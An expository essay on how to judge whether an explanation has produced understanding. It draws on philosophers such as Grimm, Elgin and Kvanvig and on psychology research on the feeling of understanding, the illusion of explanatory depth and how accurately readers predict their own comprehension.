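# Judging Whether an Explanation Has Produced Understanding

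## Truth, explanation, understanding and the feeling of understanding

To understand something is to see why it is so, or how its parts fit together. Most people assume they have understood an explanation when it makes sense to them and they no longer feel puzzled, and then they move on. Philosophers of science have argued for decades about the value of that feeling, and psychologists have studied how often it misleads people. Researchers in artificial intelligence now face the same problem, because machines write explanations that people find convincing. In everyday speech, people don't clearly distinguish truth, explanation, understanding and the feeling of understanding, so these terms need separate definitions.

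Suppose someone asks why summer is warm and is told that the Earth is then nearer the Sun. The answer is short and fits her experience that things are hotter close to a fire, so she feels that she understands. It is true that summer is warm, but the explanation is incorrect. The Earth is closest to the Sun in early January, during the northern winter, and its distance from the Sun changes by only about 3% over the year. Summer is warm because the Earth's axis is tilted, so for some months one half of the globe faces the Sun more directly and has longer days. She doesn't understand why summer is warm, because she has the wrong cause, yet she feels about as sure as she would if she were right.

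Textbook drawings may have contributed to her mistake. The philosopher Catherine Elgin (2022) notes in *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods* that diagrams of the Earth's orbit typically show an ellipse much longer than it is wide, although the orbit's two axes are almost equal. The exaggeration does no harm if readers learn from it only that the orbit is an ellipse, but those who take the shape literally will think the Earth's distance from the Sun varies greatly, and could easily conclude that this causes summer.

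Truth, correct explanation, understanding and the feeling can come apart in other ways too.

| Case | Is the claim true? | Is the explanation correct? | Does the person understand why? | Does the person feel that they do? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A reader hears that summer is warm because the Earth is then nearer the Sun | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| A reader hears that the whole Earth has summer in July, for the same reason | No | No | No | Yes |
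| A reader hears about the leaning axis, cannot picture it, and stays puzzled | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A student works out from the leaning axis that Sydney is warm in December, but doubts that she has really got it | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A driver correctly believes that a bad ignition switch killed his dashboard gauges, with no idea how | Yes | Yes | Barely, if at all | Perhaps |
| A computer has checked a proof that no person has followed | Yes | The proof is valid; nobody has yet drawn an explanation from it | No | No |

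A *verified truth* is a claim that a reliable check, such as a machine-checked proof, has established, whether or not anyone understands why the claim holds. The check settles whether the claim is true but leaves open everything to the right of the truth column.

Carl Hempel, whose account of explanation dominated the field until the 1970s, observed that a poor explanation can satisfy people, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) adds that a good one may not. Hempel concluded that "comprehensible" was a psychological term with no place in the logic of explanation. In *Focusing on Scientific Understanding*, De Regt, Leonelli and Eigner (2009) start from the same observation but conclude that understanding depends on the person. An explanation relates a theory to the phenomenon it explains, while understanding also involves someone who understands, so nobody can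 say whether an explanation "gives understanding" without saying to whom.

### What grasping adds to a true belief

Philosophers distinguish understanding *why* something is so from understanding a *subject*. A person understands why a house burned down, or why summer is warm, when she grasps what accounts for that fact. She understands a subject, such as astronomy or the politics of a country, when she grasps how a whole body of information fits together. Errors count differently in the two cases, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* explains. If faulty wiring burned the house down and the owner blames an arsonist, he does not understand why it burned, however much else he knows about the fire. But a person can understand a subject despite some minor errors. Experts hold some false beliefs about their own fields, so if one minor mistake ruled out understanding,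 almost nobody would understand any subject.

Believing a true sentence is not enough in either case. The driver in the table comes from the philosopher Stephen Grimm's *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?* (2006), in which a mechanic tells the owner of a 1991 Volkswagen that his gauges are dead because of a bad ignition switch. The owner believes this with excellent reason, but he has no idea how a switch could have that effect. A mathematics student may be in the same position. She may accept on her teacher's word that a certain proof explains a theorem, that the key step is a fact about divisibility, and whatever else the teacher adds, and still not see why the theorem holds. Grimm argues that a person can accept any number of such statements without grasping the explanation.

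On Grimm's account, the student lacks the ability to answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. Grimm takes from the philosopher James Woodward the idea that someone who grasps how one thing depends on another can answer such questions. For example, someone who grasps the correct explanation of the seasons will answer that they would all but vanish if the Earth's axis were upright, and would change very little if its orbit were a perfect circle. The woman who believes that the Earth's distance from the Sun causes the seasons gives the opposite answer to both questions, which reveals an error she had missed because she felt she understood.

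Philosophers disagree about how much of this ability a person needs. Bradford Skow, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, holds that someone can know that litmus paper turned red because it touched acid and still not understand why, because they have no idea how acid does this. Grimm thinks such a strict rule would exclude most everyday understanding. People who chop onions understand why their eyes are watering, though few could describe the chemistry. Others reply that these people do understand, but only a little. That seems the most useful answer for anyone assessing a reader, since it replaces a yes-or-no question with one about which what-if questions the reader can answer. Kareem Khalifa doubts that the abilities are anything special and thinks that understanding amounts to knowing a correct explanation, though he does not deny that people who understand have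 abilities.

An examiner can test such abilities. *Demonstrated understanding* is understanding that a person shows by doing something it makes possible, such as predicting a new case or finding an error. The student who predicts a warm December in Sydney has demonstrated some understanding, whether or not she feels that she understands.

### De Regt's three senses

Henk de Regt, one of the editors of the 2009 volume, distinguishes three senses of "understanding". The first is the feeling of understanding, the "aha" that may come with an explanation. The second is understanding a theory, which means being able to use it. The third is understanding a phenomenon, which is scientists' ultimate aim. De Regt holds that the feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for actual understanding, but other philosophers give it some value as evidence.

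Understanding a theory is easy to confuse with understanding the world. In de Regt's sense, a theory is intelligible to scientists when it has qualities that help them build models with it, and this depends on their skills as well as on the theory. In 1926, the physicists around Copenhagen and Göttingen believed they could understand atoms through matrix mechanics, an abstract mathematical theory. Erwin Schrödinger complained that nobody could visualise this theory, and most other physicists sided with him.

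A person can also understand a false theory. Someone who thoroughly understands the theory that summer comes when the Earth is closest to the Sun will notice that it implies both hemispheres have summer in the same months, and will reject it because they don't. Someone who merely finds the theory satisfying may not notice the problem. An explanation can therefore make a theory completely clear without giving any understanding of the phenomenon, and a reader who reports that "it all makes sense now" may have understood only the theory.

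### Does understanding require truth?

Grimm argues that understanding requires truth, and that truth alone is not enough. He was replying in part to Linda Zagzebski, who had argued that nobody can understand something without being aware of understanding it. In his example, a refrigerator has stopped working, and you see that it is unplugged and think you understand why. In fact a short circuit stopped it, and someone then pulled out the plug because they were afraid of a fire. You felt that you understood why it had stopped, but you didn't. Zagzebski's defenders might say that you at least understood something general, that refrigerators need electricity. Grimm points out that this is also a claim about how the world works, and could equally have been false.

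Jonathan Kvanvig distinguishes understanding from knowledge, though he accepts that understanding requires truth. He imagines a reader who learns from an accurate book why the Comanches dominated the southern plains of North America. Every other book within reach is full of errors, and she picked the accurate one by chance. Many philosophers would say that she does not *know* why the Comanches were dominant, because she was right by luck. Kvanvig says that she still understands why, because understanding depends on seeing the connections among her true beliefs, not on how she acquired them.

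Grimm argues against this with cases in which luck seems to prevent understanding as well. In one, a man whose coffee has been drugged hallucinates his dog bumping the table and a vase crashing to the floor, and the dog happens to be doing exactly that. Grimm thinks the man doesn't understand why the vase fell, since the drug could as easily have made him see a cat or a Frisbee. He makes the same point about a book on the Comanche whose author invented everything and happened to be right. For a reader who finds the one honest book among many bad ones, Grimm borrows a case from John Hawthorne in which six children each pick a book at random, and only one book gives the right capital of Austria. When asked which child knows the capital, people tend to name the one whose book gave "Vienna". Grimm concludes that when this kind of luck doesn't prevent understanding, it doesn't prevent knowledge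 either.

He is persuasive about invented sources but less decisive about lucky choices, where he admits that the verdict depends on the details of the case. Both sides rely largely on intuitions about odd cases, and experiments on how people judge such cases have given mixed results.

Elgin's challenge goes deeper, because she denies that the content has to be true. Elgin (2007), in *Understanding and The Facts*, calls the demand for truth "unduly restrictive", on the ground that scientists constantly understand things through models they know to be false. The ideal gas law is the usual example:

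pV = nRT

Here p is the pressure of a gas, V its volume, n its amount, T its temperature and R a constant. The law leaves out any attraction between molecules, and the model behind it treats them as perfect spheres. No real gas is like that. Physicists do have a more accurate formula, the virial equation:

pV/NkT = 1 + B/V + C/V² + D/V³ + …

In this equation N is the number of molecules, k is a constant, and each further term depends on more detailed assumptions about the forces between molecules. Physicists can make the equation as precise as they like by adding terms. They still use the simple law, and Elgin thinks they are right to, not just because it is convenient. At low pressure the extra terms make no real difference, and they obscure the relation between pressure, volume and temperature that the simple law shows clearly. In her view, too much information gets in the way of understanding.

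She extends the argument to beginners. A seven-year-old who believes that humans descended from apes has a central belief about evolution that is strictly false, since humans and the other great apes share an ancestor that was not an ape. But the child still understands more than one who thinks that humans did not evolve. Similarly, Copernicus understood the planets better than Ptolemy did, even though he wrongly thought that the Earth moved in a circle.

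Her critics have two good replies. Michael Strevens argues that a sound idealisation is false only about things that make no difference to what it explains, and so gets right whatever does make a difference. Duncan Pritchard observes that a physicist can accept the gas law as a useful fiction without believing it, so her beliefs about gases may all be true. A physicist who took the law literally would understand gases less well. Pritchard's reply fits the child and Copernicus badly, since both believed what they said, and Elgin's position looks stronger in those cases. She still requires, in *Models in Scientific Understanding* (2018), that a person's commitments on a topic be "grounded in fact" and responsive to evidence. The distance theory of summer fails that requirement, and it isn't a simplified version of the correct account because it is wrong about the one thing that makes the difference.

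### What a judge has to check

In this subject, a *judge* is whoever decides whether an explanation has succeeded: the reader, a teacher, a panel of raters or a computer program. All three philosophers would want a judge to reject the distance theory, however satisfied its readers are, but they disagree about harder cases.

Suppose a student asks an unreliable chatbot why the sky is blue, gets a correct answer, and can apply it to new cases. A judge who follows Kvanvig would credit her with understanding. A judge who follows Grimm also has to ask where she got the explanation, and may well decline to credit her, because the chatbot could so easily have misled her. Her answers won't show whether the source was reliable, so this judge needs to know something about the source and whether she checked it.

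Suppose a teacher explains gas pressure by treating molecules as perfect spheres. A judge who checks each sentence for truth will fail the explanation. Elgin would have the judge ask whether the falsehood helps the student see a real pattern, and whether the student knows where the pattern stops. The judge can't answer the second question from the explanation alone, because it is about the student. The standard is also hard to apply, because the author of a bad explanation will call its falsehood "a helpful simplification" too. A judge can guard against this by asking what would change if the missing detail were restored. Restoring the molecules' real shapes would change almost nothing in the explanation of a gas at low pressure, but restoring the tilt of the Earth's axis would overturn the whole account of the seasons.

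### Faithfulness

Explanations of an AI system's decisions can also be judged by their *faithfulness*, which is how accurately they reflect what actually produced the decision. Suppose a bank's program refuses a loan application, and the explanation cites the applicant's low income. Her income is low, and low income is a sensible reason to refuse a loan, but the program in fact responded to her postcode and would have refused her at any income. The explanation's faithfulness is poor because it is wrong about why the program refused her, even though what it says about her finances is true and the refusal may have been prudent.

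An explanation can be faithful without giving a good reason. If a program that reads X-rays detects pneumonia by a mark that one hospital's scanner leaves on the film, a faithful explanation will cite the mark, even when the diagnosis is right. This explains the program's output but not the patient's illness. A faithful explanation can also fail to help anyone. A complete printout of every calculation in the program would omit nothing, but no one could read it. A readable account of a large system has to simplify, which again raises Elgin's question of whether the omitted parts made a difference to the decision.

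The applicant cannot settle any of this by rereading her letter. It seems reasonable to her to the extent that it fits what she already believes about loans, and an unfaithful explanation can fit those beliefs perfectly. The bank can do better by running the program again with a higher income and the same postcode, which tests a what-if question on the system itself.

### Certificates

Judges often pass their verdict on to someone else. A *certificate of understanding* is a statement that a particular person has understood a particular matter, on which others may rely. Examples are a pass in an examination and a doctor's note that a patient understood the risks of an operation. Arguing against Hempel in 1962, the philosopher Michael Scriven insisted that understanding is no more a matter of how one rates oneself than knowledge is, and that examiners test both. A certificate differs from a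 judgement that a text is clear, which concerns the text and an imagined reader, since someone may read a clear text and learn nothing from it.

A *false pass* is a certificate given to someone who has not understood, and it mostly harms the people who rely on it. The woman with the distance theory does little damage if she keeps it to herself, but if an examiner certifies her to teach geography, her pupils will learn it too. The examiner therefore has to state exactly what the certificate covers. A few questions about an upright axis and December in Sydney can support the claim that someone understands why summer is warm, but not the claim that she understands climate.

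## What produces the feeling of understanding

According to the cue account, people judge their own knowledge from signs that psychologists call *cues*. A reader who finishes a paragraph about the seasons cannot inspect what she has learned from it. She could test herself by asking what would happen if the Earth's axis were upright, but most readers don't. She does notice that the sentences were easy, that she knew the words, that nothing seemed to clash, and perhaps that the point came to her all at once. These experiences often accompany understanding, so she takes them as signs of it and feels that she understands.

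The table gives four common cues, with the seasons as the example.

| Cue | When it goes with understanding | When it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of reading | She knows the background, so a passage on the Earth's tilt gives her no trouble | The prose is simple because the writer left out the difficult step |
| Familiarity | She has used the idea before to work something out | She has often heard the phrase "axial tilt" and never used it |
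| Coherence | The parts fit together and also fit facts she can check, such as a warm December in Sydney | The parts fit together only because nobody has mentioned Sydney |
| Sudden arrival of an idea | She knows enough about the topic for a good answer to stand out | A misleading hint prompted the idea, or the "aha" came from something else |

If this account is right, strengthening a cue should strengthen the feeling, even when it teaches the reader nothing. The simplest experiments change how a statement is presented but not what it says. In *Moment of (Perceived) Truth*, Webb, Laukkonen and colleagues describe one in which Sascha Topolinski and Rolf Reber gave people an anagram or a mathematical problem, then showed them a solution after a shorter or longer delay. People were more inclined to believe a solution that came sooner. Webb and colleagues list other things that make material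 easier to process and may have similar effects, including repetition, colour and a readable font. However, these experiments mostly test whether people judge a short statement to be true, and someone can accept a statement without feeling that they understand why it is true.

*Your Understanding Is My Understanding* is more relevant here because its participants rated their own understanding. Its four experiments described unfamiliar natural phenomena to people without explaining them. People who heard that scientists understood a phenomenon rated their own understanding of it higher than people who heard that scientists did not yet understand it. The difference disappeared when people heard that the scientists were keeping their explanation secret. People seem to count an explanation they could look up as partly their own.

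Experts also rely on cues, and a correct answer can be one of them. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil, 2026) recounts how Isaac Newton had to work out in the 1690s which of three dice outcomes was the most probable. He calculated the right answer, but his verbal explanation of why it was right would have given wrong answers to slightly different versions of the problem.

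### Anagrams that make statements seem true

An *insight experience* is the sudden "aha" that accompanies a solution or idea and makes it seem right. In *Insight and the selection of ideas*, Laukkonen, Webb and colleagues (2023) propose that this feeling helps people choose among their ideas when they don't have time to check them all. On this theory, the feeling reflects how well a new idea fits what the person already knows. People with sound knowledge of a topic should therefore tend to have it about good ideas, and on laboratory puzzles it usually accompanies correct solutions. But people may also attach the feeling to something that merely happens at the same moment.

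In *The Dark Side of Eureka* (2020), Ruben Laukkonen and three colleagues gave 300 people general-knowledge statements, some of which contained a scrambled word, as in "ithlium is the lightest of all metals". Participants tried to unscramble the word and then rated how likely the statement was to be true. They gave higher ratings when they had solved the anagram, even if the statement was false. The effect was largest when they also reported an aha moment, at 0.63 standard deviations (Cohen's d). Psychologists usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. Solving the anagram gave participants no evidence for the statement, since unscrambling "kgraaoosn" into "kangaroos", for example, doesn't show that kangaroos keep growing until they die.

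A weakness of the experiment is that the researchers could choose who saw an anagram but not who solved it. Someone who already believes that lithium is the lightest metal will find "ithlium" easier to unscramble, and will also rate the statement as true. Using false statements reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because people hold false beliefs too. The team later ran three experiments with more than 4,000 people, using claims such as "free will is a powerful illusion", and again found that people believed claims more when they came with an irrelevant aha moment.

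Hilary Grimmer and colleagues avoided part of the problem by inducing misleading aha moments themselves. As Laukkonen and colleagues describe it, participants read a list of related words and then saw an anagram that looked as if it belonged with them but spelled something else. After a list of medical words, for example, someone might "see" another medical word in the letters. Participants had far more false insights after such a list than without one, and a second experiment found the same. Because the researchers controlled the hint, prior belief in the answer can't explain the difference.

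An aha seems less trustworthy when an idea has no single right answer to fit. *The Aha! Glow* (McGuinness, Schooler and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed two weeks of diaries in which 53 professional writers and 45 physicists recorded their most creative idea of the day. The writers at first rated the ideas that had come with an aha as highly creative, but rated them lower six months later. The physicists' ratings of their aha ideas held steady or rose. Both groups were rating their own work, so the study doesn't show which ideas were good.

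### Irrelevant neuroscience and analogies

Belief in a statement is only indirect evidence about the feeling of understanding. In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008), Deena Weisberg, Frank Keil and colleagues got more direct evidence by asking people how satisfying they found explanations of psychological findings. One of these findings was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that they have trouble setting their own knowledge aside. The bad one merely repeated that people make mistakes about what others know. The researchers then added to each explanation a remark about brain scans and the frontal lobes that did nothing to explain the finding.

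The 81 participants with no training in neuroscience could tell good explanations from bad ones, but they found the bad ones much more acceptable when these included the remark about the frontal lobes. Their average rating of the bad explanations rose from about −0.7 to about 0.2 on a scale from −3 to +3. A group of 22 students taking a neuroscience course made the same mistake, but 48 experts did not, presumably because they knew enough to see that the remark was irrelevant.

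Later studies gave mixed results. In a 2024 meta-analysis of 60 experiments from 28 publications, *Neuroscience Explanations Really Do Satisfy*, Elizabeth Bennett and Peter McLaughlin found that irrelevant neuroscience had a small but reliable effect, which varied considerably between studies. The effect was stronger for text than for pictures of brains. It was also stronger for people's satisfaction and their ratings of their own understanding than for jury verdicts or for how convincing they found an argument, so irrelevant neuroscience does more to make people feel that they understand than to change what they decide. Emily Hopkins, Weisberg and Jordan Taylor found in 2016 that people also prefer explanations in other sciences when they include irrelevant information from a more basic science, such as chemistry in an explanation of something biological.

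Analogies are harder to judge because many of them do help. Allison Jaeger and Jennifer Wiley found in *Reading an Analogy Can Cause the Illusion of Comprehension* (2015) that adding an analogy to a science text could make readers worse at judging how well they had understood it. This may be because an analogy gives readers a familiar picture that feels equally clear where it is right and where it is wrong. A reader who learns that electricity flows through a wire like water through a pipe can correctly predict that a narrower wire will carry less current, but the same picture suggests that electricity will pour out of a cut wire. She will discover the error only if she tries to use the picture.

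### The illusion of explanatory depth

People also overestimate their understanding of things that nobody has explained to them. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed this in 2002 and called it the *illusion of explanatory depth*. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants first learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They rated how well they understood how 48 items work, such as a zipper and a can opener. They then wrote step-by-step causal explanations of four of them, answered a question about each that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. In the full version, they rated their understanding again after each of these stages. Ratings dropped strongly, and many participants were shocked at how little they knew.

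The philosopher Petri Ylikoski (2009), in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, reports four causes that Keil suggested:

- People mistake what they can see in an object for what they could describe without it. Anyone holding a zipper can see the slider and the teeth.
- They understand what a part is for and assume that they also understand how it works. A driver who knows that brakes stop the car may feel that she understands brakes.
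- An explanation has no obvious end point, so people don't know what a complete one would look like and can't easily check theirs against it.
- They rarely explain how things work, and so get little practice and few reminders of past failures.

These causes also suggest why the illusion depends on the material. Rozenblit and Keil found that it was much smaller for facts, such as the names of capital cities, and for film plots, and that it disappeared for procedures such as cooking pasta. You can test directly whether you know the capital of Peru by trying to recall it, so you have less need of cues. Most people who rate how well they can cook pasta have done it many times. The result for films is less secure, because a University of Waterloo thesis, *A Two-Effects Model of Explanation on Exposing the Illusion of Understanding*, found an illusion for familiar film plots, though again none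 for common procedures.

Some of the illusion comes from the wording of the question. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that "How does this work?" is ambiguous, since someone who asks it about a Bluetooth speaker usually wants to connect a phone, not learn about radio waves. Participants who rate how well they understand a zipper may likewise be thinking of what it does, and realise only when they have to explain it that the researchers meant the mechanism. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, tested this on 83 students, who had to explain a zipper and a hand-operated air pump. Half the conditions used the original wording, while the others asked students from the start to rate how well they understood the physical and mechanical workings. The more specific wording shrank the illusion considerably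 (d = 0.60) and eliminated it for the pump.

That result weakens the claim that people badly misjudge a clearly specified ability. But the illusion can still do harm, because outside the laboratory people seldom specify what they mean. A reader who says "I see how that works" may have understood only what the thing does, and neither she nor her listener will notice.

The basic effect has held up well. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, found it again for devices in three preregistered studies (ones whose plans were recorded before data collection) with 607 people in total. There is less support for what most psychologists had assumed, that ratings fall because trying to explain a zipper reveals the gaps in one's knowledge of zippers. Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, had people rate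 six items, explain one, and then rate all six again. Ratings also fell for the five items they hadn't explained. In the second and third experiments, a control group copied out a description of a bedroom instead of explaining anything.

| Experiment | Item they explained | Items they did not explain | Control group, which explained nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: six devices, 240 people | 3.99 to 3.60 (d = 0.20) | 3.99 to 3.45 (d = 0.37) | No control group |
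| 2: six devices, 327 people | 3.47 to 3.11 (d = 0.19) | 3.47 to 3.03 (d = 0.44) | 3.56 to 3.37 (d = 0.13) |
| 3: devices, natural phenomena and policy questions, 264 people | 4.07 to 3.86 (d = 0.11) | 4.01 to 3.59 (d = 0.22) | 4.10 to 3.95 (d = 0.08) |

The figures are average ratings on a seven-point scale before and after the writing task. In the third experiment, explaining how a speedometer works lowered people's ratings of how well they understood snow. The middle column has a larger d because it averages five ratings per person, which vary less than a single rating. Meyers and colleagues warn against concluding that explaining one thing affects ratings of everything else more than ratings of the thing explained. The last column matters more because it shows that merely rating the items a second time lowered the ratings somewhat. In the third experiment, the rating of the item people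 had explained fell by only 0.21, against 0.15 in the control group. The instructions in these two experiments defined "understanding" as being able to give the full causal chain, so the ambiguity that Silk-Eglit and Kurtz identified can't fully explain the drop in ratings either.

The Waterloo thesis proposes that explaining something has two effects. It shows people the gaps in their knowledge of that thing, and it temporarily makes them feel less knowledgeable about most other things. Using ChatGPT's scores of participants' explanations, the thesis found that the drop in people's ratings of their own understanding was related to the gap between how well they thought they understood an item and how well they explained it, but only for the item they had explained. This fits the two-effects model if ChatGPT's scores were accurate. A lower rating after explaining shows that someone has lost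 confidence, but finding out how much they understood requires reading their explanation.

People can lose the feeling of understanding without changing their views. In *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding* (2013), Philip Fernbach and colleagues reported that people who tried to explain how a political policy would work became more moderate about it. FORRT's record of replications lists two later failed attempts to repeat the finding. In one of them, by Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio, participants reported less understanding after explaining the policies, but their positions stayed as extreme as before.

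### Clarity as a reason to stop

The sense of understanding is fallible, but it can still be useful. Nobody has time to understand everything completely, and Ylikoski, following Keil, suggests that this sense helps people decide when they know enough to go on. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues in *The Seductions of Clarity* (2021) that relying on it this way leaves people open to manipulation. He calls the sense of clarity a "thought-terminating heuristic", a rule of thumb for ending an inquiry. If people stop investigating once an idea seems clear, someone can keep them from finding its flaws by making it seem clear.

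Nguyen then explains how someone could fake clarity, starting from what real understanding is like. People who understand a subject can quickly classify new cases, see connections, come up with explanations and pass them on to others. A manipulator therefore needs a system of ideas that makes all of this feel easy. He has an advantage over an honest teacher because he can choose ideas for the feeling they produce, whether or not they are accurate.

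Nguyen's two main examples are conspiracy theories and the standardised measures that bureaucracies use. Someone who believes that a single secret group controls events can quickly explain a bank failure, an election and an epidemic. A university that reduces teaching to a score can immediately compare any two departments, and its managers may feel that they now have a clear view of teaching, although the score leaves out most of what teachers do. This can happen without anyone at the university intending to deceive. Language models raise the same worry because they can produce fluent explanations of almost anything.

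The evidence supports only part of this argument. The experiments with anagrams and irrelevant neuroscience show that people can become more convinced or more satisfied for reasons unrelated to the quality of what they have read, but they don't show that these people then stop looking. Shiffrin and colleagues suggest that a satisfying explanation may discourage some scientists from looking deeper, but they didn't measure this.

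A fairly simple experiment could test Nguyen's claim that a feeling of clarity leads people to stop inquiring. Two groups would read the same flawed explanation, but one group's version would seem clearer for some irrelevant reason. Everyone could then consult as many further sources as they liked. If Nguyen is right, readers of the clearer version should consult fewer sources and miss the flaw more often. If they consulted just as many and found the flaw just as often, clarity would not be ending their inquiries, and a manipulator would gain little by faking it.

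Some evidence already counts against a simple version of Nguyen's view. People who find an explanation more satisfying also tend to be more curious about related questions, even though their satisfaction is at most weakly related to how much they have learned. But this evidence may count against his view less than it seems to. A committed conspiracy theorist is often extremely curious and will spend years asking which other events the secret group arranged, but he no longer asks whether the group exists. An experiment on clarity would therefore have to record which questions people go on to ask, as well as how many.

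## How often the feeling is right, and whether it counts as evidence

People often have bad reasons for feeling that they understand, but the feeling might still be right most of the time. To find out, psychologists usually give people several short texts, ask them to predict how well they will do on a test of each, and then give them the tests. They can compare the predictions with the scores in two ways.

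*Relative accuracy* is how well a person's ratings of their own comprehension rank what they understood well above what they understood badly. *Calibration* is how closely the level of their confidence matches the level of their performance. Suppose a reader studies five texts, with these results:

| Text | Score she predicts (%) | Score she gets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Seasons | 90 | 50 |
| Tides | 80 | 70 |
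| Vaccines | 70 | 30 |
| Earthquakes | 60 | 60 |
| Rust | 50 | 40 |

Five texts make ten pairs. On six of the pairs, she did better on the text that she expected to do better on. For example, she expected to do better on tides than on rust, and she did. On the other four she got the order wrong, as with seasons and tides. The usual measure of relative accuracy is a correlation called gamma:

gamma = (pairs in agreement − pairs in disagreement) / (all such pairs) = (6 − 4) / 10 = 0.2

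Gamma runs from −1 to +1, and guessing gives 0 on average. Leaving out ties, a gamma of 0.2 means the reader picks the better understood of two texts 60% of the time. In general, the proportion is (1 + gamma)/2.

We measure calibration by comparing the average score someone predicts with the average they get. Someone who predicts 70% and gets 50% is overconfident by 20 points. The same idea applies to confidence in single answers. Someone who is 80% sure of each of a hundred answers is well calibrated if about eighty are right.

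A person can do well on one measure and badly on the other. If this reader took 20 points off every prediction, her average prediction would match her average score, but she would still rank the texts in the same order, so her gamma would still be 0.2. Another reader who predicted exactly 20 points too many for every text would have a perfect gamma of 1, though he would be as overconfident as she was before the adjustment.

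The right measure depends on the decision. A student who can reread only one of two chapters needs relative accuracy, but one deciding whether to stop studying needs calibration, since she could rank all her chapters correctly and still fail the exam. Calibration is also harder to measure, because it requires comparing the rating with a test score, and a rating of 5 out of 7 for understanding tides doesn't correspond to any particular score.

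Five texts are too few to judge one person by. Someone who ranked them at random would get at least six of the ten pairs right about 41% of the time, so researchers average gamma over many readers.

### Readers and their texts

Prinz and colleagues (2020) combined studies of readers who had no special help and found an average correlation of +.24 between predictions and scores. Griffin, Wiley and Thiede (2019), in *The Effects of Comprehension-Test Expectancies on Metacomprehension Accuracy*, give a similar average of about .27 from several earlier reviews. Some studies use a correlation other than gamma, but if these averages are treated as gammas, readers pick the better understood of two texts about 62% to 64% of the time. At that rate, a student who rereads whichever chapter feels worse will choose the wrong one more than a third of the time, compared with half the time by guessing.

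These figures may slightly understate how accurate the feeling of understanding is. A score on a handful of questions depends partly on luck, so even a reader who knew exactly what she had understood would not reach a gamma of 1. Predicting a score also involves guessing what the questions will be like.

Someone who has read about the seasons may remember phrases and statements from the text, and she may also have formed a mental model of how the Earth's tilt gives Sydney a warm December. She needs the model to draw conclusions that the text doesn't state. But when researchers ask how well people have understood a text, many readers judge this by how much of it they can remember.

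Griffin and colleagues tested whether readers would judge their understanding better if they knew what understanding would require. In the first of four experiments, they told some readers to expect questions about details, told others to expect questions that required inferences, and told the rest nothing about the questions. The readers who expected inference questions predicted their inference scores more accurately than their memory scores. Everyone else predicted their memory scores more accurately. In a later experiment, readers learned what kind of test to expect only after they had finished reading, and this still helped. Learning this so late couldn't have changed how they read, so they must have judged the same reading by different cues. Readers apparently have evidence about their understanding that they don't use unless someone tells them what understanding means.

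Writing a summary after a delay also helps readers judge their understanding. Immediately after reading, a reader can write a decent summary from remembered phrases. Once she has forgotten the phrases, she has to rely on what she understood, so difficulty writing the summary is a sign that she hasn't understood the subject well. Griffin and colleagues describe a 2010 study in which readers said they judged their understanding by how much they could recall, whether they had summarised the text immediately or later. Recall was a better guide after the delay.

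Some students had help judging how well they understood what they read, including writing summaries after a delay, drawing a map of the concepts, reading everything twice and knowing what kind of test to expect. Across 26 comparisons, the correlation between students' judgments and their test scores averaged .41 with help and .14 without. Even with help, students would misjudge which of two texts they understood better about three times in ten. Their comprehension improved only slightly.

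Explainer videos are a harder case, because many people watch one and do nothing further with it. Hörnlein and Kulgemeyer (2025), in *Learning Science and the Illusion of Understanding*, showed trainee primary-school teachers a seven-and-a-half-minute video about energy. Some of the students then had half an hour to apply the concept to new cases, such as a car driving up a hill. Their belief that they had understood fell from 3.60 to 3.30 on a five-point scale, while students who only watched the video rated theirs 3.59. Both groups got about half the questions right on a test of the concept, so the exercise made students less confident without measurably improving their knowledge.

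It is less clear whether the exercise also made them better judges. Belief correlated with test scores at .21 among students who had only watched the video and at .36 among those who had done the exercise. Each group had fewer than a hundred students, so the difference could easily be due to chance. These correlations compare students with one another, so they show whether the more confident students knew more. They don't measure relative accuracy as defined above, which is whether a student can tell which parts she has understood. In a second study, belief did not correlate significantly with scores immediately after either of two exercises. A month later the correlation was .50 among students who had done an exercise and .03 among those who hadn't, but only 48 students remained in that comparison.

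*Good Learners Are Poor Monitors* (Hu and colleagues, 2025), a meta-analysis covering 2,406 people, found that better learners were slightly worse at telling which items they would remember. They remembered more of the items they had expected to forget, so their errors came from underconfidence. This result can't be assumed to hold for comprehension, because Griffin and colleagues' experiments show that the same predictions can fit memory better than comprehension, or the reverse. In Hörnlein and Kulgemeyer's first study, by contrast, belief followed test scores most closely among the students who scored highest, although those groups were very small.

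### Sudden solutions

Insight experiences have a much better record than readers' predictions. The psychologist Carola Salvi and her colleagues gave people puzzles with a time limit of about 15 seconds. In one experiment, participants saw three words, such as "crab", "pine" and "sauce", and had to find a word that combines with all of them ("apple"). They then reported whether the answer had come to them as an insight or through step-by-step analysis. Otto reports in *Trust Your Aha! Moments, Experiments Show They're Probably Right* that 94% of the insight answers were correct, against 78% of the analytic ones. When people had to recognise an object in a scrambled picture, the figures were 78% and 42%.

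Guessing explains part of the gap. Someone working step by step can guess from a partial solution when time runs out, whereas an insight tends to come complete or not at all. *Normative Data for 84 UK English Rebus Puzzles* attributes this explanation to Salvi's team. The timing of errors in the word puzzles supports it, since 34% of the answers given in the last five seconds were wrong, compared with 10% of the earlier ones, and most of the late errors came from analysis.

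The definition of insight may explain some of the rest. Danek and Wiley (2017), in *What about False Insights?*, quote a typical instruction that defines an insight as an answer participants feel fairly confident about without checking it. People who follow such an instruction will tend to report their surest answers as insights. Since people are more often right when they are sure, this partly explains why studies that use the instruction find that insights are more often right.

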